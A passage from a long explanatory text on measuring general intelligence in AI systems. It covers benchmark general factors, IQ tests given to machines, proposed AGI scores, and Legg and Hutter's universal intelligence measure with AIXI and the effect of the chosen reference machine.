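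Newer models have better data and training methods. If these raise a single underlying ability, subtracting the trend removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure, so it would be wrong to treat the adjusted share as the true one either. The adjusted share shows only whether models released at about the same time still differ along a single dimension, which matters to a buyer choosing among current models.

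### Size as a confound or a cause

For older models, researchers worried more about size than date. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Kearns predicted each puzzle score from size, then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component's share of the total variance fell from about 62% to 49%.

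Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is best explained as a proxy for size, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the factor, so more than half had some other source. A rival statistical model included the effect of size and also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits of 0 and 100%. It had two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But when Kearns rescaled the scores and left size out, the result was almost the same, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor split mainly because of the rescaling.

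In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%, and using only the models' ranks raised it to 94.5%. Neither change alters which model did better on any benchmark, but a factor's share depends on the distances between scores, which tests measure poorly.

Even if the factor did follow size closely, it could still be real. Children with bigger feet know more words only because they are older, whereas adding parameters, along with the data and computing power to train them, makes a model better at many tasks. Size is therefore one cause of general ability, and a researcher who removes its effect also removes some of that ability.

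A general cause should act mostly through the general factor. Hardy and colleagues found this pattern for model size when they separated the general factor from the benchmark-specific ones. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor, while five of the six specific factors changed by between -0.08 and 0.13. The sixth, for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose by 0.52, which makes sense if larger models store more facts.

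Most companies no longer publish parameter counts for their newest commercial models, so Zhu adjusted for date instead. In a subset of 58 models, also adjusting for the computing power used in training did not increase the adjustment's effect.

### Shared methods, near-copies and chosen tests

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and have a similar internal design. These similarities limit the ways models can differ, though they can't directly produce a correlation, which depends on differences between models. If every developer uses the same method and some can afford to apply it at a larger scale, the models will lie along a single line from weak to strong. Krakauer describes 2023 and early 2024 as a period when laboratories competed mainly by building larger models of the same kind.

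Many entries on open leaderboards are near-copies of other entries. Anyone can download a model, retrain it slightly, average it with another or compress it, and submit the result under a new name. Hardy and colleagues warn that such entries make a sample look larger than it is and bias the results towards the most popular families. Suppose a leaderboard has 200 versions of one strong model and 200 of one weak model. Any two benchmarks on which the strong model is better will correlate highly, but the 400 entries contain little more information than two entries would.

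Including near-copies of a model in the sample doesn't always strengthen the general factor. In Zhu's study, the factor explained a larger share of the variance when near-copies were removed, perhaps because changing a model's settings affects some abilities more than others. For example, more time to think may help a model with physics problems without helping it recall facts, and the general factor doesn't account for that uneven gain.

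The selection of benchmarks also favours positive correlations between scores, before anyone calculates a general factor. Researchers want tests that separate current models, so they publish new ones that are hard for the best models and retire those that every model passes. If stronger models did no better than weaker ones on a test, it would look flawed, and few people would report results on it. Developers then work to improve their scores on the tests that remain in use.

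A popular benchmark can change what later models learn. Psychologists also select intelligence tests to some extent, but their choice of test doesn't change how the people who take it grew up.

### Saturation and the claim that the factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked around the start of 2024 and then weakened as developers began to specialise. The argument is based on a comparison of models from successive periods on four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

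| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The final figure rests on four models, which is far too few. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component's share reached 64% in 5% of cases, and high shares are more likely to occur by chance with four models. Krakauer also calculated the component for all models up to each date, a set that grew to 22. Its share on the same four benchmarks never fell below 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%.

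The pooled figures can't settle the question either, because early models dominate them and the time trend inflates them. Krakauer's better evidence compares seven models from each of two periods on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. Each period is short enough that the time trend should matter less, and Krakauer attributes the fall to real divergence between models. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and high scores can weaken correlations without any change in the models' abilities.

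A benchmark saturates when the best models come close to its maximum score, as able people do on a test that is too easy. Luck then accounts for more of the remaining differences between models. On a test of 250 questions, chance typically moves a score near 90% by about 2 points. If the models' true scores spread by 15 points, a true correlation of 0.9 with another benchmark appears as 0.89. If the spread shrinks to 2 points, luck accounts for half of the variance in scores, and the same correlation appears as 0.64.

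Zhu cites a 2026 study by Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Replacing saturated benchmarks restores the spread of scores but changes the battery, so researchers can't track models on one fixed set of tests for long. Zhu's 79.4% and the 75% of Haznitrama and colleagues come from harder benchmarks and mostly newer models. These figures give no sign that the factor has collapsed, but they can't be compared directly with figures from 2023.

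Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor by subtracting the first component from the five benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of -0.24, which Krakauer interprets as evidence that models trade one ability against another. But the subtraction would produce about this average even without such trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly -0.25.

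The variation around that average is more informative, because it shows that some benchmarks share more with each other than with the rest, as verbal tests do in people. Competition mathematics and hard science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53.

### Whether one number predicts the rest

A factor analysis describes scores that the researcher already has. A more practical test is to hide some scores and see how well the others predict them.

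Zhu hid the models' scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customer requests, and predicted them from the models' results on the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 in standardised units, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

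The improvement appeared with two linear methods, which predict a score as a weighted sum. With two tree-based methods, which sort the models into groups by a series of cut-offs, three factors did worse than the average, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear results because those methods predicted better overall, and 96 cases are few for the tree-based ones. The small gain is still much less certain than the success of the plain average.

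The first of the three factors, which had the largest share of the shared variance, accounted on its own for only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores. It was a far worse summary than the sum of the scores. Zhu reports that the data only weakly determine this factor's direction, which also helps explain why its share changed so much when a few configurations were dropped from the sample.

Work-like benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Three factors improved the prediction of the other eight benchmarks slightly more, by 0.048 on average, so scores on all kinds of benchmark contain some information that one number leaves out.

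Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, reached a similar result on a larger scale. To avoid near-copies, they tested 65 distinct models from 26 organisations, mostly leaving out reasoning models, on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They then used a statistical model to predict a new AI system's scores on 112 tasks it hadn't attempted from its answers to a few questions. The statistical model included a general ability and three further abilities, and after 16 well-chosen questions its predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

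A statistical model with a single ability predicted less accurately than one with several, and the gap grew when the questions came from more varied tasks. Still, predicting 112 results from 16 answers is possible only if the tasks have a great deal in common. The extra abilities improve the predictions, but a general factor accounts for most of their accuracy.

Reducing models to one number loses the most information near the top of a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by their general factor, after allowing for who had submitted them and how they were tuned, their ranking correlated with the leaderboard at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%.

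### A deep ability or a bundle of separate ones

In models, as in people, a single dimension could capture so much for different reasons. Epoch AI contrasts two possible explanations, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and raising it makes their models better at everything. In a contingent world, there are many abilities and each takes separate work to improve. Developers pay for all of that work because customers want models that have every ability.

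Benchmark scores would look much the same whether the general factor comes from something the tasks share or only from developers' budgets and skill. In the second case, the tasks need not share any processes, unlike the tests in Thomson's sampling model. Developers with more money and skill tend to build models that do better on many tasks, even if improving at one task doesn't help with another. Similarly, rich countries tend to have better roads, schools and hospitals, even though building roads doesn't teach people to read.

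AI's history contains examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks after training mainly to predict text from the web.

Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent view is the second component in its data. This component gives positive weights to benchmarks that involve long computer tasks, and negative weights to several vision tests and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

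This is weak evidence, as Epoch AI says, because the component was only on the borderline of what random data would produce. A second dimension is also compatible with a deep general ability, since people differ in verbal and spatial skill as well as in g. Developers spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which is better evidence that skills need to be trained separately, but those tasks might also improve performance elsewhere.

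One way to test whether the general factor reflects a deep ability would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and see whether scores on it correlate with general capability. If the ability is deep, they should. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't tell what counts as unusual.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test by giving ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep view would predict. But one part, a set of picture puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this contrast, since the 95% interval for the lower correlation runs from about -0.6 to 0.7.

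Researchers can train an AI model on one skill and measure what happens to the others, a more direct test that psychologists can seldom carry out. Hardy and colleagues came close to this by comparing models tuned in different ways. Models tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, 1.03 lower on the factor specific to a test of reasoning about stories, and slightly lower on the general factor. The gain was very consistent across samples of questions, but the loss was much less so. The comparison isn't an experiment, because the people who tuned these models may also have made other changes.

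Two experimental studies from 2025 suggest an answer between the extremes. Maggie Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by trial and error, with a reward for right answers, also improved in other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general ability. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used trial-and-error training in six areas. Models got better at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, even when they trained in other areas. Improving at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables required direct training in each.

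These studies used models much smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may transfer skills more widely. The results suggest that the general factor holds firmly among familiar skills, but that beyond them it depends on what developers include in training. A model's general score would then predict its performance on a new task much better if the task resembled its training than if no developer had thought to include it.

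The difference also affects forecasts. In a contingent world, scores can keep rising together as long as developers can afford the data and computing power to improve each skill. If their funding were cut, they would have to choose which skills to improve, and the correlations between benchmarks would weaken. In a deep world, the same cut would slow progress on all benchmarks.

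## Human intelligence tests given to machines

In 2003, a computer program written for a third-year student project in Australia scored about as well as an average person on IQ tests. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) reports scores from 59 to 112.5 on 12 tests, with an average of 96.

The program had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It identified each type of question from keywords such as "number" and "sequence", then tried a few rules. For a number series, it checked whether the numbers rose by a fixed amount, by a fixed multiple or in some other common pattern. It searched the word list to find letters that end one word and begin another. It had no method for pictures, directions or odd-one-out questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the marks that guessing would earn on average. They also retyped most of the questions in a format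 the program could process.

The program's scores varied far more than a person's would. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by Hans Eysenck, but 59 and 60 on two others. If two IQ tests correlate at 0.8, a person who scores 112.5 on one should score about 110 on the other. A score of 59 would be below that prediction by more than five standard deviations of the prediction error. The program's skill at number series, like a pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic, was no evidence of other abilities.

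The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011 that computers should take IQ tests, and offered to help write a special battery for them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the student program had already shown the idea's weakness. Examiners could always replace the questions that programs answer easily with ones that they can't. But the test would then resemble a CAPTCHA (the distorted letters that website visitors have to read), which separates people from the machines of its day without measuring the intelligence of either.

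Choosing the tests with the highest g loadings wouldn't help measure machine intelligence. A short program can complete a series, a task with a high loading among people, while computers found it hard to read distorted letters, which presumably has a very low loading. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo pointed out that a loading describes a population, and that machines had no obvious population to take an average from. Researchers have since found strong general factors among language models, which answers part of this objection. But loadings estimated among models don't show whether the human loadings apply to them.

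### How language models score

The journalist Maxim Lott regularly gives AI models IQ tests and publishes the results. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on Mensa Norway's online test, which would put a person ahead of more than 99% of the population. It scored 116, ahead of about 86%, on a similar test that had never been online. The 20-point gap would be expected if o3's training data included the public puzzles or discussions of them, but it could also arise because the private test is harder.

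Researchers can avoid this risk by generating new puzzles. Haznitrama and colleagues wrote a program that makes text versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of working out what belongs in the empty cell of a three-by-three grid. With eight answers to choose from, Grok 4 Fast got 69% right and GPT-5 got 54%, while nine people averaged 43%. The models generally did worse on picture matrices than on text ones, whereas people in an earlier study averaged 81% on picture matrices.

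The text puzzles in that comparison differed from the picture puzzles, and nine people is a very small sample. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison, in which models received the same problems either as images or as written descriptions. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher with the descriptions, enough to move them from below most people's scores to above them. The higher score might be a better measure of how well a model reasons, since the model's difficulty seems to lie in seeing the puzzle. But the description picks out the relevant shapes for the model, and a person taking the test has to do that unaided.

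A model's score also depends on how it has to give its answer. When the models had to write out the missing cell instead of choosing it, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56% to 38.5%, while GPT-5's rose from 54% to 60.5%.

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that human tests and language models are fundamentally incompatible. Reddy tested models on four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model and reported IQs from 85.0 to 121.4. Each answer got two marks, one for exactly matching the expected answer and one from another AI model, which judged whether the answer contained the right idea. On knowledge questions, every model got 100% for exact matches but 25% to 62% from the judge. Reddy calls this statistically impossible under valid measurement.

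A marking fault would explain the reported pattern better. In Reddy's own example, a model names Paris as the capital of France and adds some history, so it fails the exact match but satisfies the judge, which is the reverse of that pattern. Reddy also calculates the probability of eight models all getting 50 questions right as about 10^-120. This assumes that every answer is a coin toss, but models that knew the answers, or a script that marked everything correct, would produce perfect scores every time. Reddy gives no proof of the "theorem" that the general factor in language models shares nothing with human g. The IQs are also unreliable, since the top model scored 121.4 by one method and 80.7 by another.

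### When two groups' scores are comparable

Measurement invariance, the condition that makes two groups' scores comparable, has an exact definition. Let X be the score on a test, θ the ability behind it and G the group a test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if, for every score x and every level of ability,

P(X = x | θ, G) = P(X = x | θ)

In words, once a test-taker's ability is known, their group gives no further information about how they will score.

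A version of the one-factor model shows what can go wrong. Write the score as

x = τ + λθ + e

where λ and e are again the loading and the specific part, and τ is the score expected at an ability of zero, which serves as the reference level. Invariance requires τ, λ and the distribution of e to be the same in both groups. If only τ differs, the gap between the two groups' average scores is

(τ₁ − τ₂) + λ(θ₁ − θ₂)

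where θ₁ and θ₂ are now the groups' average abilities. With a loading of 5, a lead of 10 points could mean that one group is two units higher in ability. It could also mean that the groups are equally able and something else about the test, such as a clearer translation, is worth 10 points to one of them. The scores on that test alone can't separate the two.

Results from several tests can be used to check whether g alone explains the difference between two groups. If it does, and all the tests are invariant, the gap on each test should be proportional to that test's loading on g. A group that is one standard deviation higher in g should lead by 0.8 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.5 on a test with a loading of 0.5. A small lead on the first test and a large one on the second would need another explanation.

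Researchers can't run this analysis on a single AI model, because the loading and τ describe a group. They could run it on hundreds of models and hundreds of people, but to put both groups' abilities on one scale, they would need some questions that they had reason to think worked the same way for both.

### The Flynn effect

The condition can fail even between parents and their children. In 1984 James Flynn reported that Americans had gained nearly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. Resetting the average to 100 with each new edition of a test had hidden the rise, but people who took both an old and a new test scored higher against the old norms. In 1987 he reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a generation across 14 countries. Dutch conscripts had gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on a test derived from Raven's matrices.

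Taken at face value, the Dutch figures mean that the average conscript of 1952 would have had an IQ of 80 by 1982 standards. Flynn doubted that the younger generation was that much more intelligent, since nobody had noticed a surge in genius.

The gains also don't follow the g loadings. On the main American test for children, scores rose between 1947 and 2002 by about 24 points on a subtest that asks what two things have in common, but only by 2 to 4 points on vocabulary, arithmetic and general information, though all four subtests load substantially on g. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested five data sets for measurement invariance between generations and found that it didn't hold, so a rise in the underlying abilities couldn't by itself explain the gains.

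Flynn thought scores had risen because people had learned to think in scientific categories. A child in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while the examiner wants to hear that both are mammals. Someone who has learned to look for the category scores higher with the same general ability, g. The gain is real and useful, but in the equation it is a rise in τ.

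Those generations had the same kind of brain and often answered the same questions. A language model differs from a person in far more ways than a grandchild does from a grandparent, so assigning it a human-equivalent IQ requires much stronger evidence than its raw score.

### A score for artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither statement included a definition or a test.

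*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of its mental abilities. Its total score covers ten domains from the CHC model, each worth a tenth.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain an event in world history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
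| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | Infer an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add to a list and reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
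| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A system that scored 100% would count as AGI. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available and grade the answers by hand. This makes the score harder to train for, but graders may give the same system different scores.

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, because neither kept learning after its training ended. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual remedies "contortions". For example, a developer can put weeks of notes into the text a model reads before it answers, but this is expensive and eventually fails as the notes accumulate.

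In October 2025, Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Newer models seem to have no official scores. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) used the original figures.

### Objections to the score

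*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the human theory leaves the most important decisions open: how to adapt the tests, how to weight and combine the domains, and what memory a model may use. The choice of memory can change a result substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, according to the AGI Society.

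The score depends just as much on the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws its domains from the CHC model but gives half the total to sensorimotor ability. GPT-5 averages 77.5% of the maximum in mathematics, reasoning, vision and language, so it would score about 39% under that formula if it got zero for sensorimotor ability. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs.

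Yet sensors contribute much of their score. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 12 came from vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that involve pictures or sound. GPT-4 had scored zero on all of these. Under the same weights, an adult who could neither see nor hear could lose up to 28 points, though nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

The standard of 100% is also higher than the definition suggests. Few well-educated adults could do all of the following: solve the calculus problems, describe Iran's Guardian Council and discuss the poses of Greek statues. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% means mastery of every domain rather than a college degree. They concede that other weights could be reasonable, that the examples are specific to English, and that a model scoring 90% overall but lacking lasting memory would be badly impaired.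 They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

### Google DeepMind's alternative

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a Google DeepMind framework that gives no total score. Like the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, it has ten parts: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. The researchers drew these from experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as from tests of individual differences. They treat speed as a separate measurement, partly because it depends on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the score.

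The framework requires private tasks checked by an outside party and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. This would produce a profile showing what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary systems and don't score any real one. They say attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition still lack good tests.

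A human sample would fix one weakness of the AGI score, because it shows what people can do. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as likely to perform well in many real-world settings. But that standard is more demanding than it sounds. If people's scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and correlate with one another at 0.5, only one person in 11 meets it.

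The two proposals also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a way to hide a model's poor recall. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, but they admit that a memory test means little if the system can look up the answers. They compare the problem to saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

### A map drawn from human differences

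The domains of human intelligence are a sensible place to start when testing machines. Psychologists have spent a century finding out which mental abilities go together and how to test them separately, and nobody has a comparable classification for machines. Scoring each domain separately can also reveal a weakness that a total score would hide, such as GPT-5's inability to store new memories. And because psychologists defined the domains for other purposes, an AI company can't change them to suit its own model.

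Psychologists mapped human abilities by studying differences between people, so their map tends to leave out whatever everyone does equally well. Almost every adult, for example, can recognise a cup from an unusual angle and knows that it may break if it falls. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo observed that ordinary IQ tests leave out such shared abilities, though tests for young children or animals include some of them.

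Hendrycks and colleagues filled some of these gaps with tasks that few adult IQ tests would include, such as judging whether an event in a video is physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott reported in 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance on a benchmark of this skill. Yet this skill and four other visual skills together make up only 4% of the total score, and research on human differences doesn't show whether that is too little.

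Percentiles magnify small gaps on easy tasks. If 99% of adults recognise at least 98 of 100 objects, a system that recognises 97 ranks with the bottom 1% of adults, as does one that recognises 30.

An IQ test can miss a severe memory impairment. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. He couldn't live independently, but his IQ was 112 when psychologists tested him two years later.

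## Universal intelligence, the average over all computable environments

The domains in the AGI scores come from research on people. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that was not based on any species, so they built one from the theory of computation and called it universal intelligence. It adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments.

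### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after any history. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

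Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions, as animal trainers do, because a tester can explain a goal in words to a person but not to a dog or to many machines. The rule for giving rewards is part of the environment, so the same framework covers chess, mazes and school examinations.

The best agent may depend on how long the test lasts. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns their totals are about 90 and 36, but after 1,000 turns they are about 900 and 936. Researchers usually discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then someone has to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time. An agent's value in an environment, V, is its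 expected total reward there.

### Why equal weights can't separate agents

Combining the values in a plain average fails because all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 in their no-free-lunch theorems.

Prediction has the same difficulty. Suppose each environment is a string of three bits, and an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. Whatever bits the agent has already seen, half of the remaining possible strings continue with 0 and half with 1, so any prediction is right in half of them. Averaged over all eight strings, an agent that looks for patterns scores 1.5 points, and so does one that always predicts that the pattern will break.

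Unequal weights break the tie. If 000 and 111 each count three times as much as any other string, an agent that predicts the next bit will match the previous one averages 1.83 points, and one that predicts it will differ averages 1.17. Bruce Edmonds argued in 2006 that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights aren't equal. Equal weights are impossible with infinitely many environments.

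The theorem doesn't determine which unequal weights to use. Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. An examiner who asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Although 58 is consistent with the four numbers, examiners still mark it as wrong on intelligence tests.

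Preferring the simple explanation can fail in a particular case. In another of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time you say yes, but will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might say no and survive. A measure of intelligence should therefore reward sensible choices on average across many environments.

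### Complexity and the formula

The Kolmogorov complexity of something, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but most long irregular strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The program has to run on a particular computer, called the reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

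Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, since a bit has two possible values. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Complexity is different from difficulty. An intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy. Legg and Hutter use complexity because an agent has to work out which environment it is in, and Occam's razor applies to that guess.

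### From a random agent to AIXI

An agent that acts at random gets a low score because it can't exploit any regularity. Deep Blue has a high value in chess, but chess has little weight because its rules need a fairly long program, and Deep Blue does badly in nearly every other environment. A basic learner scores higher than both because it can exploit many simple environments. It keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation, chooses the best action 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random.

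More flexible learners score higher still. Unlike the basic learner, one that remembers the last two turns can succeed in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. One that also looks two turns ahead will give up a small reward now for a larger one next turn.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score on this measure. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each a starting probability of 2^(−K). As observations arrive, it raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted them and lowers the rest, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It scores highest because it maximises exactly the sum that defines the measure, so its score is no evidence that the measure is right. Nobody can build AIXI, since no program can calculate K for every environment.

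How people would score on this measure is unknown. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score much above some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, mention a related test in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. They suspect that the test's randomly structured environments suited algorithms better than people.

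AI models are also hard to place on this scale. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is a method of learning. It should therefore be compared with the way a language model is trained, or be given the same training data before it is compared with the finished model.

### The same agents on another reference machine

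Consider a learner that earns reward in two environments and a specialist that earns it in a third. Neither earns anything elsewhere.

| Environment | Reward | Complexity on machine 1 | Complexity on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Learner earns 0.6 | 2 | 12 |
| Second | Learner earns 0.5 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | Specialist earns 1 | 10 | 1 |

On machine 1, the learner scores 0.6/4 + 0.5/8, or about 0.21, and the specialist scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. On machine 2, the specialist scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.0002. The learner's score falls from more than 200 times the specialist's to less than a two-thousandth of it, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

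This is consistent with the invariance theorem, although the theorem seems to forbid it. Under the theorem, changing the reference machine changes complexities by at most a constant, because the new machine can run any program written for the old one if it first reads an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length. In the example, no complexity changes by more than 10 bits, so the theorem holds with interpreters of that length.

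The formula weights each environment by 2^(−K), so ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024, even when the shortest program is a million bits long and ten bits barely change its length. The shortest programs have the largest weights, and for them ten bits is a large change. The theorem guarantees here only that an agent keeps at least 1/1,024 of its score, and the learner keeps exactly that fraction.

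Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that using a different machine could change how agents ranked. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple.

### How far the choice of machine can go

Eight years later, Hutter helped to prove that without such a restriction the effect has almost no limit. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI itself scores close to zero on some machines. The construction begins with the first action of the AIXI designed for an ordinary machine. It then uses an environment that gives no reward ever again after that action, and the full reward after any other. A machine can be chosen that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight by making every other program about ten bits longer. On that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with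 a different action scores at least 0.999.

They also show that any computable policy, even doing nothing, is nearly the best possible on some machine. For example, an environment could reward the agent as long as it does nothing and permanently stop the rewards once it acts. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, doing nothing scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter's own proof uses a subtler environment. It behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of environments while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this environment, because the ordinary mixture would produce the same observations. If this environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, departing from the policy is worth at most 1/101, so following the policy is best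 whenever its expected future reward is more than 0.01.

An AIXI designed for such a machine would obey too. In a task that gives one point for each correctly predicted bit, it could follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. Its score on the ordinary machine could be close to the lowest possible.

The choice of machine matters much less for a system that only predicts. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors to Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, on which AIXI is based. The method receives the correct answer whatever it guessed, so the effect of a bad starting assumption fades. An agent's actions, however, affect what it observes, so an agent that starts by assuming an action is dangerous may never try it and learn that it is safe.

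When agents have a fixed lifetime, a suitable choice of machine can even give all policies the same score. Each program on this machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. The actions don't affect the average score over all such strings, so the no-free-lunch result holds again. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because even its shortest program has more bits than the agent has turns.

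### The search for a natural machine

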